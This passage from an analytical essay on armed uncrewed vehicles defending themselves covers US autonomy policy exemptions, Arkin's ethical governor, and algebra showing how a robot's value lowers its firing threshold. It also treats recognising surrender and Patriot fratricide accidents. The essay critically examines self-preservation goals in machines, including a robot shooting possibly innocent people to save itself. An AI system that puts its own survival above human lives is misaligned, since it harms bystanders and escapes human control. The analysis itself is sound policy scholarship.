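Warship status is even harder to get. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and be "manned by a crew" under military discipline. Stamper points out that nothing expressly requires the officer or crew to be aboard, so remote operators could arguably count. That reading stretches the word "manned", but a navy has good reason to argue for it, because warships are allowed to carry out offensive operations in wartime.

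In its handbook, the US Navy claims sovereign immunity for every state-owned craft on non-commercial government service, crewed or not, which would bar other countries from arresting, searching or inspecting it. If the Navy is right, a foreign crew that winches an American drone out of international waters is breaking the law. But that doesn't mean the owner may shoot the crew. In her article, Stamper assumes, without analysing the point, that seizure should count in the same way as destruction, even though the people seizing the vehicle may not have fired a shot.

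### A code of conduct for drones

Stamper wants states to settle these questions before the next incident. A new treaty would take too long and probably fail, so she proposes a non-binding agreement, which an American president could join without the Senate's approval. Her model is the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of safety and signalling procedures that 21 countries, including China and the United States, adopted in 2014. Negotiations on the code had begun by 1998, so even a non-binding agreement can take more than 15 years.

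Under her agreement, states would accept that destroying or seizing an uncrewed craft can be an armed attack, and that repeated attacks can be counted together. Military craft would have a stronger claim to defence than private ones. States would agree not to use force before an attack when only an uncrewed craft is at risk, except on the spot. They would explain any force they used in a detailed letter to the Security Council.

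The ban on early force is the most useful part for a designer, because it would rule out a robot that attacks whatever looks suspicious. The clause on armed attacks is the hardest to get countries to accept. It would make the American legal position an international one, and the countries whose signatures matter most include China and Iran, which have seized and shot at uncrewed vehicles. Both have large drone fleets of their own, which gives them some reason to sign. A shorter code on keeping a safe distance and announcing recoveries would probably attract more signatures, but it would not settle when force is allowed.

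### What the orders allow

An officer who sees a boat closing on her drone will follow her rules of engagement rather than consult ICJ judgments. Under the unclassified part of the American standing rules, which date from 2005, a unit commander has both a right and an obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile acts include force against American forces or "designated" persons and property, and force that directly impedes the forces' mission.

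A drone's place in that scheme isn't obvious. The commander may have a duty to defend it if it is part of the unit, but if it is property, someone may have to designate it before it can be defended. The wording about impeding the mission could cover a crew that drags a surveillance drone aboard without threatening anyone. An officer who takes the obligation seriously may feel bound to fight for an uncrewed boat, which would defeat the restraint that Arkin hoped robots would make possible.

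The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), a guide for officers who draft these rules, is more cautious about property. As Stamper reports, it allows for deadly force to protect property that is "mission essential" or that the rules specify, for example because it holds classified systems. She reasons that if armies limit killing to protect property during a war, states should limit it at least as strictly in peacetime, when a shot might start a war.

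Her conclusion is reasonable, but these limits are policy, and a government can loosen them quickly. "Mission essential" is also a worryingly broad phrase for a thief, a fisherman or a foreign coastguard, because a commander who sends a drone on a mission can usually say that the mission needs it.

A designer could limit the damage by having the orders list the few components, if any, that justify deadly force, and leave out anything the robot can erase. The robot could then hold its fire once it had erased its memory.

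### Who holds the right, and who answers for it

An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to claim individual self-defence, so the legal basis for defending it is the commander's authority to protect her unit. When the boat's gun selects a target and fires, it carries out a decision she made when she switched it on. She may have made that decision hours earlier, about boats in general rather than the one the gun fires on.

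That kind of delay makes it hard to assign blame. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, so the drones search the area for individual tanks. If they hit an unlawful target, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

A self-defence mode is vaguer still, because the commander doesn't approve any target. Suppose the gun kills a fisherman who came too close. The operator had four seconds to look at a blip. The commander had authorised the mode for a patrol area that her staff thought was empty, and an engineer had set the software's threshold two years before. Each of them may have behaved reasonably, and criminal law usually requires intent or recklessness, so quite possibly nobody would be guilty of a crime.

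Under official American policy, people remain responsible. The directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That leaves open which person is responsible. The state is easier to hold to account, because it is responsible for what its armed forces do even when no individual has committed a crime. It can compensate the fisherman's family, and a government that lets its robots shoot to protect themselves should be ready to do so without first finding a culprit.

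### What the Pentagon lets engineers build

The American directive, 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, keeps the weapon within limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, and a designer who wants a robot to protect itself can use almost all of the exemptions.

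| How the uncrewed vehicle protects itself | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| It is unarmed, and it evades or retreats | The directive doesn't apply |
| It jams equipment, using no lethal or physical force | No, even if nobody is supervising |
| It fires only at targets that an operator has selected | No |
| It selects and fires at equipment, and an operator can stop it | No |
| It selects and fires at equipment, and no operator can stop it | Yes |
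| It selects and fires at people | Yes, even with an operator supervising |

The row about a supervised gun that fires at equipment comes from paragraph 1.2.d(3), which covers the defence of "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". The paragraph before it, which covers the defence of places and platforms with people in them, is much narrower. It exempts a gun that protects sailors from the review only if the gun is used for local defence, to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too large numbers for a person to handle one at a time. Paragraph 1.2.d(3) does not set this condition for a gun that protects a robot.

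This is backwards, because letting a machine choose targets makes most sense when a human would be too slow and people will die if the defence fails. The wording for uncrewed vehicles allows a supervised gun to select a boat that has been approaching for twenty minutes, even when no lives are at stake on the defended side and an operator has plenty of time to choose. It also omits the words "local" and "intercept", so the gun need not be close to the vehicle or wait for an attack. This gap is the basis for Kallenborn's remark about drones in enemy territory.

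The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The first version of the policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), exempted supervised weapons only when they defended crewed platforms and installations. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new text revised the old policy without radically changing it, and found it inadequate. That is fair on the whole, but the change was substantial for uncrewed vehicles.

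The directive gives no reason for the difference. The drafters may have been thinking of drones that shoot down other drones, where a mistake would destroy only hardware, but they could have said so.

Every exempt weapon still needs realistic testing and a legal review, and officials should record why it qualifies for an exemption. Commanders need senior approval to use it outside the exempt purposes. Outsiders can't check much of this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

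Supervision is also a weaker condition than it looks. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene". If an enemy jams the radio of a boat 200 miles out, the gun on board still meets that definition, although nobody can now stop it. Elsewhere the directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or seek an operator's input if it can't stay within its commander's intentions, and it lists jamming among the causes of failure. The safe reading is that the gun must stop choosing targets when the link drops, and designers should build that in even though the directive doesn't state it outright.

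### Whether a crewed boat is "materiel"

The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, and the Department of Defense left the definition of that word to its general dictionary of military terms. For many years the dictionary defined materiel as the items needed to equip, operate, maintain and support military activities. It gave ships, tanks and aircraft as examples and did not exclude those with people inside.

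The rest of the directive fits this broad reading. Its examples of a group of targets are a flight of enemy aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of vessels, all of which normally have crews. The 2012 version barred supervised defensive weapons from "selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 wording presumably does too. But under such a rule, a gun could still select a crewed boat. So an enemy patrol boat with eight sailors aboard is probably materiel, and a supervised gun that could sink it to defend a drone needs no senior review.

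A fishing boat, by contrast, supports no military activity, so it isn't materiel by the dictionary's definition, and sinking it would be what the directive calls an unintended engagement. But the exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, not on how often the weapon makes mistakes. A weapon intended for use against patrol boats qualifies even if it will sometimes confuse them with fishing boats. The directive requires designers to minimise failures, but explains that this means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", not avoiding them by never firing.

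"Materiel" could be read more narrowly, as a term meant to prevent any harm to people and so to exclude anything with a crew. That reading is more humane and would make the exemption much easier to defend, but the wording doesn't support it very well. A few more words would fix the problem by limiting the exemption either to targets with nobody aboard or to weapons that intercept an attack in progress.

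### The rewrite

The Pentagon has had an opportunity to make that change. President Trump ordered an update to the directive in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", but the order to update the directive doesn't mention self-defence or uncrewed vehicles. As of early December the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new text, so the 2023 version remains the one to read.

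Officials don't always describe that version accurately. One told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean approving each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office made the same mistake about the 2012 text in 2021. If the people in charge believe that a human approves every shot, they have little reason to worry about an exemption for guns that can fire without a human's approval.

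Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, isn't very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would like Congress to write the human role into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. The Senate's version, as NOTUS described it, would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, a phrase it doesn't define. It would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons.

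The reporting duty may matter more than the phrase about judgement. An operator-supervised gun on a drone doesn't have to go through senior review, so people outside the programme might first learn of the gun from a report that it had shot the wrong boat. But the bill wasn't yet law in late October, when Congress was still considering safeguards, according to Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

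Pentagon officials are under pressure to approve the use of counter-drone weapons quickly. In a memo on 5 November, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told them to record any delay or refusal of such requests as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The memo still calls for legal reviews. But a counter-drone gun is the kind of weapon a designer would fit to an uncrewed vehicle, and an official who has to explain every delay has less reason to ask whether the gun can distinguish a drone from a small boat. The ordinary checks aren't entirely reliable either. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reported in October that a congressional watchdog had found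 that Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's own guidelines.

The number of vehicles is also likely to grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new command that would supply the American forces with large numbers of cheap uncrewed craft. The command is due to start work by October 2027. An exemption that covers a few hundred expensive drones today could later cover many thousands of drones.

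### International talks

No treaty fills these gaps. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. An expert group has met since 2016. The UN wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security reported that the talks had missed their main goals, largely because governments can't agree on how to define these weapons.

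The disagreement could decide whether a ban covers a robot that defends itself. A supervised gun on a drone boat is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not a "fully" autonomous one in the ordinary sense. A ban on fully autonomous weapons might therefore not cover the gun, at least until someone jams the radio link its supervisor needs to control it.

The United States and China may have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to this when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained it. Even if both governments are sincere, "involved" could mean that an operator approves each shot, or only that an operator switched the gun on that morning and left it unsupervised.

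## What happens to targeting rules when survival becomes a goal?

Once a robot can choose its own targets, its designers have to specify in its software how much its survival counts against the lives of people nearby. They have two basic ways to do this. They can write prohibitions that the robot must never break, even to save itself, or they can assign a penalty to every bad outcome, including a bystander's death and the robot's destruction, and have the software choose the action with the lowest expected penalty.

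A robot forbidden to shoot people who may be harmless would usually behave the same way as one that weighs the risk to them against its own value. Either would back away from a boy throwing stones. They differ when the robot can save itself only by shooting someone who may be harmless. The first robot would hold its fire however valuable it was, but the second would shoot if its value were set high enough, much as the strengthened Third Law cancelled Speedy's order in Asimov's story.

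Researchers have built prototypes of both. In UNODA (2017), a collection from the UN's disarmament office, Arkin describes how Vanderelst and Winfield, in Bristol, built software that predicts and evaluates the consequences of a robot's possible actions. They tested it on two small humanoid robots, using a version of Asimov's laws. The best-known design for armed robots is Arkin's own, which relies mainly on prohibitions.

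### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech designed what he calls an ethical governor, with money from the US Army. He took the name from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. As Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the governor sits between the software that decides what the robot should do and the parts that do it, so it can block a shot before the weapon fires. It works roughly like this:

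1. The robot's control software proposes an action, such as firing at a group of people.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, orders and outside intelligence into statements, for example that the target is inside the area where the robot may attack, or that it is close to a hospital.
3. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the required level before the mission. Below that level the robot can't fire, but it can move to get a better view.
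4. It checks the proposal against every active prohibition from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the shot.
5. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order that requires the shot, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. Without one, the robot doesn't fire.
6. It compares weapons and aiming points to find the least harmful way to hit the target. If even that would do too much damage for a target of that importance, it blocks the shot.
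7. It permits the shot or suppresses it. If it suppresses the shot, it reports the reason to the operator and to the robot's planning software.

None of these steps includes the robot's own survival, but a designer could add it in two places. The designer could make survival a goal in the control software, which could then propose shots, but the governor would block any that no order required. Or the designer could add survival to the list of obligations, as an order to engage whatever attacks the vehicle. An officer could easily justify that order, because American standing rules oblige commanders to defend their units.

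Even if survival were a goal, the prohibitions would come first. If every available shot endangered a hospital, the robot would have to let itself be destroyed. The design also protects the most important prohibitions, those that come from the laws of war, by requiring a second person to authorise any edit.

### What the simulations showed

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft with orders to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks in two areas. They set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack. In one run, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property, and reported this reason to the commander. In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Arkin (2014) links the scene to a 2006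 news story about a decision not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

In another run the aircraft found a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. An order required it to attack convoys, so the governor searched for a way to do so. It chose a 500-pound bomb and a release point that would spare both buildings. The strike might still have killed the people in the taxi. Damaging the hospital was prohibited, but the governor accepted the risk to the passengers because the expected harm was low enough for the target's importance.

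These runs show that the logic works when the objects in view are already correctly identified. Arkin's team invented the figures for the weapons and the acceptable damage. Nothing threatened the aircraft in either run, so neither tested what happens when the robot's survival is at stake. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that identifying targets accurately was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations" at the time. In 2017 Arkin thought battlefield use of such technology was probably a decade or two away, and he told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon meant to use his design.

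The team also built a component that keeps a numerical "guilt" score. The score rises when operators criticise the robot or when a strike does more harm to civilians than the software predicted. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first. At the maximum score, it cannot use any weapons until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator takes responsibility for overriding the restriction.

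This conflicts badly with a survival goal, because the robot could lose its gun while someone was shooting at it. A designer who wanted the robot back would be tempted to exempt the defensive gun. Military priorities already lower the score in another way. The software multiplies each increase by a factor between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions, so the same civilian deaths add less to the score on those missions.

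### What the robot's value does to the firing threshold

If a robot decides by weighing possible losses, simple algebra gives the point at which it shoots. Suppose a person who may be about to destroy the robot is approaching, and this is its last chance to fire. Let *p* be the probability that the person is attacking, *R* the value of the robot, and *C* the loss the designer assigns to killing an innocent person.

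If the robot holds fire, it loses *R* when the attack is real, so the expected cost is *pR*. If it fires, it kills an innocent person when there is no attack, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. It therefore fires when

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *R*) > *C*, and so

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *R*)

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. With *C* fixed at 100, three illustrative values of the robot give these results:

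| Value of the robot (*R*) | It fires when *p* exceeds | Trade-off at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | One innocent death per 100 robots saved |
| 25 | 0.80 | One innocent death per 4 robots saved |
| 100 | 0.50 | One innocent death per robot saved |

The targeting software and the value of a life stay the same from one row to the next. A more expensive radar is enough to make the robot shoot on weaker evidence, unless somebody raises *C* to match. The threshold can also fall during a war. As an army loses robots and struggles to replace them, each remaining one becomes more valuable, and a robot whose software keeps *R* up to date will shoot sooner.

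Real prices give alarming results. Suppose *C* is the $13 million that American transport regulators would spend to prevent one death. A $20,000 ground robot would then fire only if the chance of a real attack was above 99.8 per cent. The threshold for a $3.7 million Predator would be 78 per cent. An armed version of the $176 million Global Hawk would fire at anyone with more than a 7 per cent chance of being an attacker. To raise that threshold to 99 per cent, the designer would have to price an innocent life at about $17 billion.

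The formula also leaves out the harm of killing the attacker. If the designer counts that harm as *A*, the robot fires only when *pR* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C* + *pA*. When *A* is at least as large as *R*, the robot never kills to save itself, however high *p* is. Anyone who programs a robot to shoot people in its own defence has therefore, explicitly or not, valued the robot above the attacker's life.

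Letting the robot retreat changes the result almost as much. Suppose that retreating always saves the robot, although a real retreat may fail, and that the lost time counts as a loss of 1 on the same scale. Shooting is then better than retreating only if (1 − *p*) × 100 is less than 1, so even the robot worth 100 fires only when *p* is above 0.99.

### When the alarm keeps sounding

The threshold is useful only if the software can estimate *p*, and a good sensor can still give a very poor estimate. For example, suppose that one approach in 1,000 is a real attack, and that a sensor flags 95 per cent of attackers and 2 per cent of innocent people. Out of a million approaches, 1,000 would be attacks. If the robot takes several independent readings of everyone, the results look like this:

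| Alarms in a row | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 902 | 400 | 69% |
| 3 | 857 | 8 | 99% |

After one alarm the person is almost certainly innocent, because innocent people far outnumber attackers. The robot worth 100 fires after the second alarm, when 31 per cent of the people flagged twice are innocent. The robots worth 25 and 1 wait for the third alarm, which raises the probability that the person is an attacker to 99.1 per cent, just above the 99.0 per cent threshold for the robot worth 1. Over the million approaches, the robot worth 100 would kill about 400 innocent people and each of the others about eight.

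Waiting for the third alarm lets about 45 more attackers through, but it spares about 392 innocent people. That is a much better result even under the settings for the most valuable robot, which give a robot and an innocent life equal weight. The simple rule doesn't account for this benefit because it compares firing now only with never firing. A better program would take another reading whenever there was time, much like Sassóli's suggestion to delay force until the last appropriate moment. But that moment may come early for a robot that has to survive, because it must stop an attacker before he is close enough to do any damage.

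These figures assume that the alarms are independent. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a real attack by 47.5 (95 divided by 2) only if an innocent person has a 2 per cent chance of setting it off each time, regardless of earlier alarms. But a fisherman whose pole looks like a rifle in one video frame will probably still look armed in the next. Suppose that an innocent person who has set off the alarm once has a 50 per cent chance of setting it off again. The true probability of an attack is then 8 per cent after two alarms and 15 per cent after three. Software that assumes independence would still calculate 99 per cent after the third alarm, and about 85 per cent of the people it shot would be innocent.

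Using a different kind of sensor for the second reading helps, as long as the two sensors don't fail for the same reason. A camera and a thermal imager may both mistake a hot exhaust pipe in a man's hands for a recently fired weapon.

The starting figure of one in 1,000 matters just as much. If an army moves the robot to a quieter district where one approach in 10,000 is an attack, two independent alarms mean an 18 per cent chance of attack instead of 69 per cent. Unless someone updates the starting figure, the robot worth 100 will keep firing after the second alarm, and more than four-fifths of the people it shoots will be innocent.

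### Fixed rules need a threshold too

A fixed prohibition on shooting civilians depends on the same uncertain identification, even though these sums seem to favour fixed prohibitions. If the prohibition were absolute, the robot would have to be certain that a target was not a civilian before it fired, so it would never fire at anyone. Arkin's governor avoids this by requiring only a set level of certainty in its third step. An officer who sets that level at 0.80 accepts the same risk of error as a designer who values the robot at 25, even if the officer has never thought about what the robot is worth. An officer who badly wants the robot back can set the level lower.

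Arkin and colleagues call the prohibitions "inviolable constraints", but they are inviolable only after the software has decided what is in front of it. The design's advantage is more modest. The certainty required to shoot does not fall during a mission, even if the robot becomes more valuable or comes under fire, and after a wrongful shooting, investigators can find out who chose the required level. That is still a strong reason to prefer the design to a formula that uses the robot's price to decide when it may shoot.

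Missing information can also defeat a prohibition. The rule that saved the mourners applies when the governor has a statement that the target is near a cultural landmark. If the map leaves out a village cemetery and the sensors don't recognise it, the governor has no such statement, and the rule doesn't stop the robot from firing. The designer could require positive evidence that no protected place is nearby, but the robot would then hold its fire in most places that nobody had surveyed recently. That restriction seems acceptable for a robot defending only itself.

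### Turning hostile intent into code

Hostile intent is much harder to encode than the location of a cemetery, which stays fixed and can be marked on a map, because intent is a fact about what people mean to do. In the UN collection, Arkin lists the general difficulties with turning ethical rules into software. The rules are abstract, their conditions are imprecise, the actions they call for are often vague, and they can conflict with no clear way to decide which one takes priority.

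An engineer writing a rule for an uncrewed patrol vessel might define hostile intent as approaching within 200 metres at more than 20 knots without answering the radio for 30 seconds. That is precise enough for a computer to apply, but it also covers a smuggler running from the coastguard or a fisherman with a broken radio hurrying home before a storm. An attacker who knows the rule can evade it by approaching at 19 knots.

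Keeping the numbers secret makes them harder to exploit, but then the fisherman can't know what to avoid. Publishing a wide exclusion zone helps him, but the attacker also learns where it begins. The engineer could replace the rule with a program trained on thousands of recorded approaches. It might handle unusual cases better, but it would still be trained on movements, and few recordings would show what the people aboard intended.

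Englert and colleagues use two thought experiments about a runaway trolley to show how far the difficulty goes. From a distance, you see a known villain who seems about to switch the trolley onto a track where people are working, and you can stop her only by shooting her. In the first version, she has just changed her mind and will leave the switch alone. In the second, she pulls as hard as she can, but rust has jammed the switch. Shooting her would do needless harm in both versions, but neither a human nor a robot could have known that. A person who seems about to destroy a robot may also be about to give up, or may have a rocket that won't fire.

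Arkin argues that robots can take far more risk than soldiers to judge whether someone is hostile, for instance by going closer. A survival goal undermines this. If an innocent life is worth 100 and a closer look carries a 10 per cent chance of losing the robot, the expected loss is 0.1 for a robot worth 1 and 10, a tenth of an innocent life, for a robot worth 100. The more valuable robot therefore has a reason to stay back, where its information is worst, and also has a lower threshold for firing on that information. A survival drive that nobody programmed could have the same effect.

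The designer can avoid most of this with a rule like Heyns's, which allows the robot to use force only against a hostile act. If someone approached suspiciously, the robot would then give a warning, retreat or call an operator.

### Soldiers who surrender to a robot

Surrender is hard for either design to handle, because it can turn a lawful target into a protected person within seconds. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. This applies even if the attacker didn't recognise the surrender but should have.

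If a target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, Arkin's governor blocks the shot and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. A robot that follows this rule could behave better than some soldiers. In the 2014 presentation, Arkin included a radio transcript from an attack helicopter in which the pilot reports that a man is wounded and another voice, apparently a commander's, replies "Hit him." The crew fired anyway. A prohibition that they couldn't override would have stopped them. But the procedure is useless if the software doesn't notice the surrender, and Arkin listed how to recognize surrender among the open research questions.

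In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) argues that recognising surrender is much harder than finding a soldier. A machine might identify an enemy by a warm body next to a rifle-shaped radar reflection. To recognise surrender, it must also tell that the soldier has dropped the rifle, left cover and raised his hands. The signals also vary: a tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Each signal expresses an intention to surrender, which may be feigned.

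Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, which makes the visible part of the problem easier. A survival goal makes the rest harder, because surrendering can look like attacking. A man who leaves cover and walks towards a robot may be giving himself up, or he may want to put a grenade under it. Suppose the enemy has faked surrender so often that the software estimates a 60 per cent chance of a trick. The robots worth 1 and 25 hold their fire, but the robot worth 100 shoots, and four in ten of the people it kills meant to surrender.

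How reliable the software must be is also debatable. Sparrow compares three standards: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they always made a reasonable effort, and near perfection. Arkin favours the first in his work on distinguishing combatants from civilians. That standard is too lenient for a robot that shoots to save itself, because it allows for mistakes that only a soldier's fear of death can excuse.

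One way to avoid the problem is to let robots attack only people who are actively shooting, since they clearly haven't surrendered. Sparrow objects that this would make the weapons much less useful militarily, because enemy troops would simply stop firing whenever a robot was near. That is a serious objection for a robot meant to attack, but it hardly matters for one defending itself, because its goal is met when people stop shooting at it. The software must still detect quickly when they stop.

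Sparrow also considers giving every soldier an electronic beacon that signals surrender, but points out that insurgents wouldn't carry one and that a soldier who lost his couldn't surrender. He sees more promise in limiting autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise or hardly arises, such as combat between aircraft, which have no widely agreed way to surrender.

Soldiers have already surrendered to robots, according to Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade. On 9 July 2025, the brigade announced that it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region without using infantry (Fratsyvir, 2025, *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops*). Aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives had attacked Russian fortifications. As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians inside held out a message, which Gwara Media translates as "We want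 to surrender". They had written it on cardboard, and Ukrainian forces spotted it through a drone, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Aerial drones then guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines.

*Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) traces the story of the surrender to the brigade's Facebook page. The brigade released a video but didn't give the date of the operation. If the account is right, it shows that a robot needn't protect itself to take part in a surrender, but it provides very little evidence about whether a machine can recognise one, because people were watching. Ground robots of this kind carry mines and blow themselves up, and this one mattered because its operators could choose not to set it off.

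A much larger surrender followed in 2026. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes an offensive in which Ukraine dropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. CNN couldn't verify the Ukrainian claims, though Russian military bloggers complained about the surrenders. Video of the prisoners shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding them. Some prisoners said they had run out of food and had been eating bark and grass, so hunger may have been as much a reason for their surrender as the robots.

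An assault like the one Axe described, with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, leaves nobody to take prisoners. Sparrow thinks this could damage the practice of surrender. He argues that soldiers who surrender may lawfully start fighting again after a reasonable time if no unit can come to collect them. Their enemies may then treat every surrender to a robot as a trick. Escorting prisoners with aerial drones, as the Ukrainians say they did, avoids this problem, but it requires a spare drone, a working radio link and an operator with time to guide them across the battlefield.

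## What has gone wrong when weapons fired in self-defence?

Warships and missile batteries have used automated defences for decades, and some have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. Official inquiries reconstructed several of these accidents almost second by second, and their findings are a good guide to how a robot's defences might pick the wrong target. One large difference is that these weapons protected people, so their crews had a reason to fire early that does not apply to a robot with no one aboard.

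### A bomber mistaken for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado bombers were returning to their base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery, a ground unit with a radar and missile launchers, shot down the second one as it began its descent, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the battery operators' screen showed it coming straight at them.

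The computer relied partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which a battery sends a coded challenge and friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado didn't reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says the aircraft's IFF had probably lost power, a fault the cockpit might not show. The battery didn't have the codes loaded for a second, unencrypted kind of challenge. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

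The crew had about one minute to decide. Their main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, but their rules of engagement also let them fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. They followed those rules, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation reached the same conclusion. The British inquiry listed the rules themselves among the causes of the accident.

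Another cause was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. It covered the many types available worldwide and was broad enough to include a bomber descending to land. The inquiry thought it should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, adds that tests had already revealed the risk of confusing aircraft with these missiles, but that nobody had fixed the problem or covered it in training.

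If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and waiting would have meant risking their own lives. Arkin hoped that a robot could take this kind of risk, and doing so here would probably have saved two people.

The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that controllers check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that the cockpit showed every kind of IFF failure. Both changes make friendly aircraft easier to recognise, but neither alters the Patriot's definition of a missile, which only the Americans could change.

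### Nine missiles and two friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriots a substantial success in Iraq overall. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. Their other two targets were the Tornado and an American F/A-18 fighter.

The Patriot crews had no orders to defend anyone against aircraft. Self-defence against anti-radiation missiles was an extra role, and judging by these totals, they seem to have fired in self-defence only once, at the Tornado.

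Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same month, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile. The Patriots wrongly shot down only two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights, but real missiles were so rare that those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of everything the Patriots fired at. An armed drone boat in a busy shipping lane would have the same problem.

The Patriots were also in danger from their own side. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. A pilot can't tell from a radar lock whether a battery is preparing to defend itself or to attack, and this one took the battery for an enemy missile site and hit it with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

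### An order to get ready

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a Patriot fired, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years and helped investigate the shootdowns, explains this change in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

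On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found an F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

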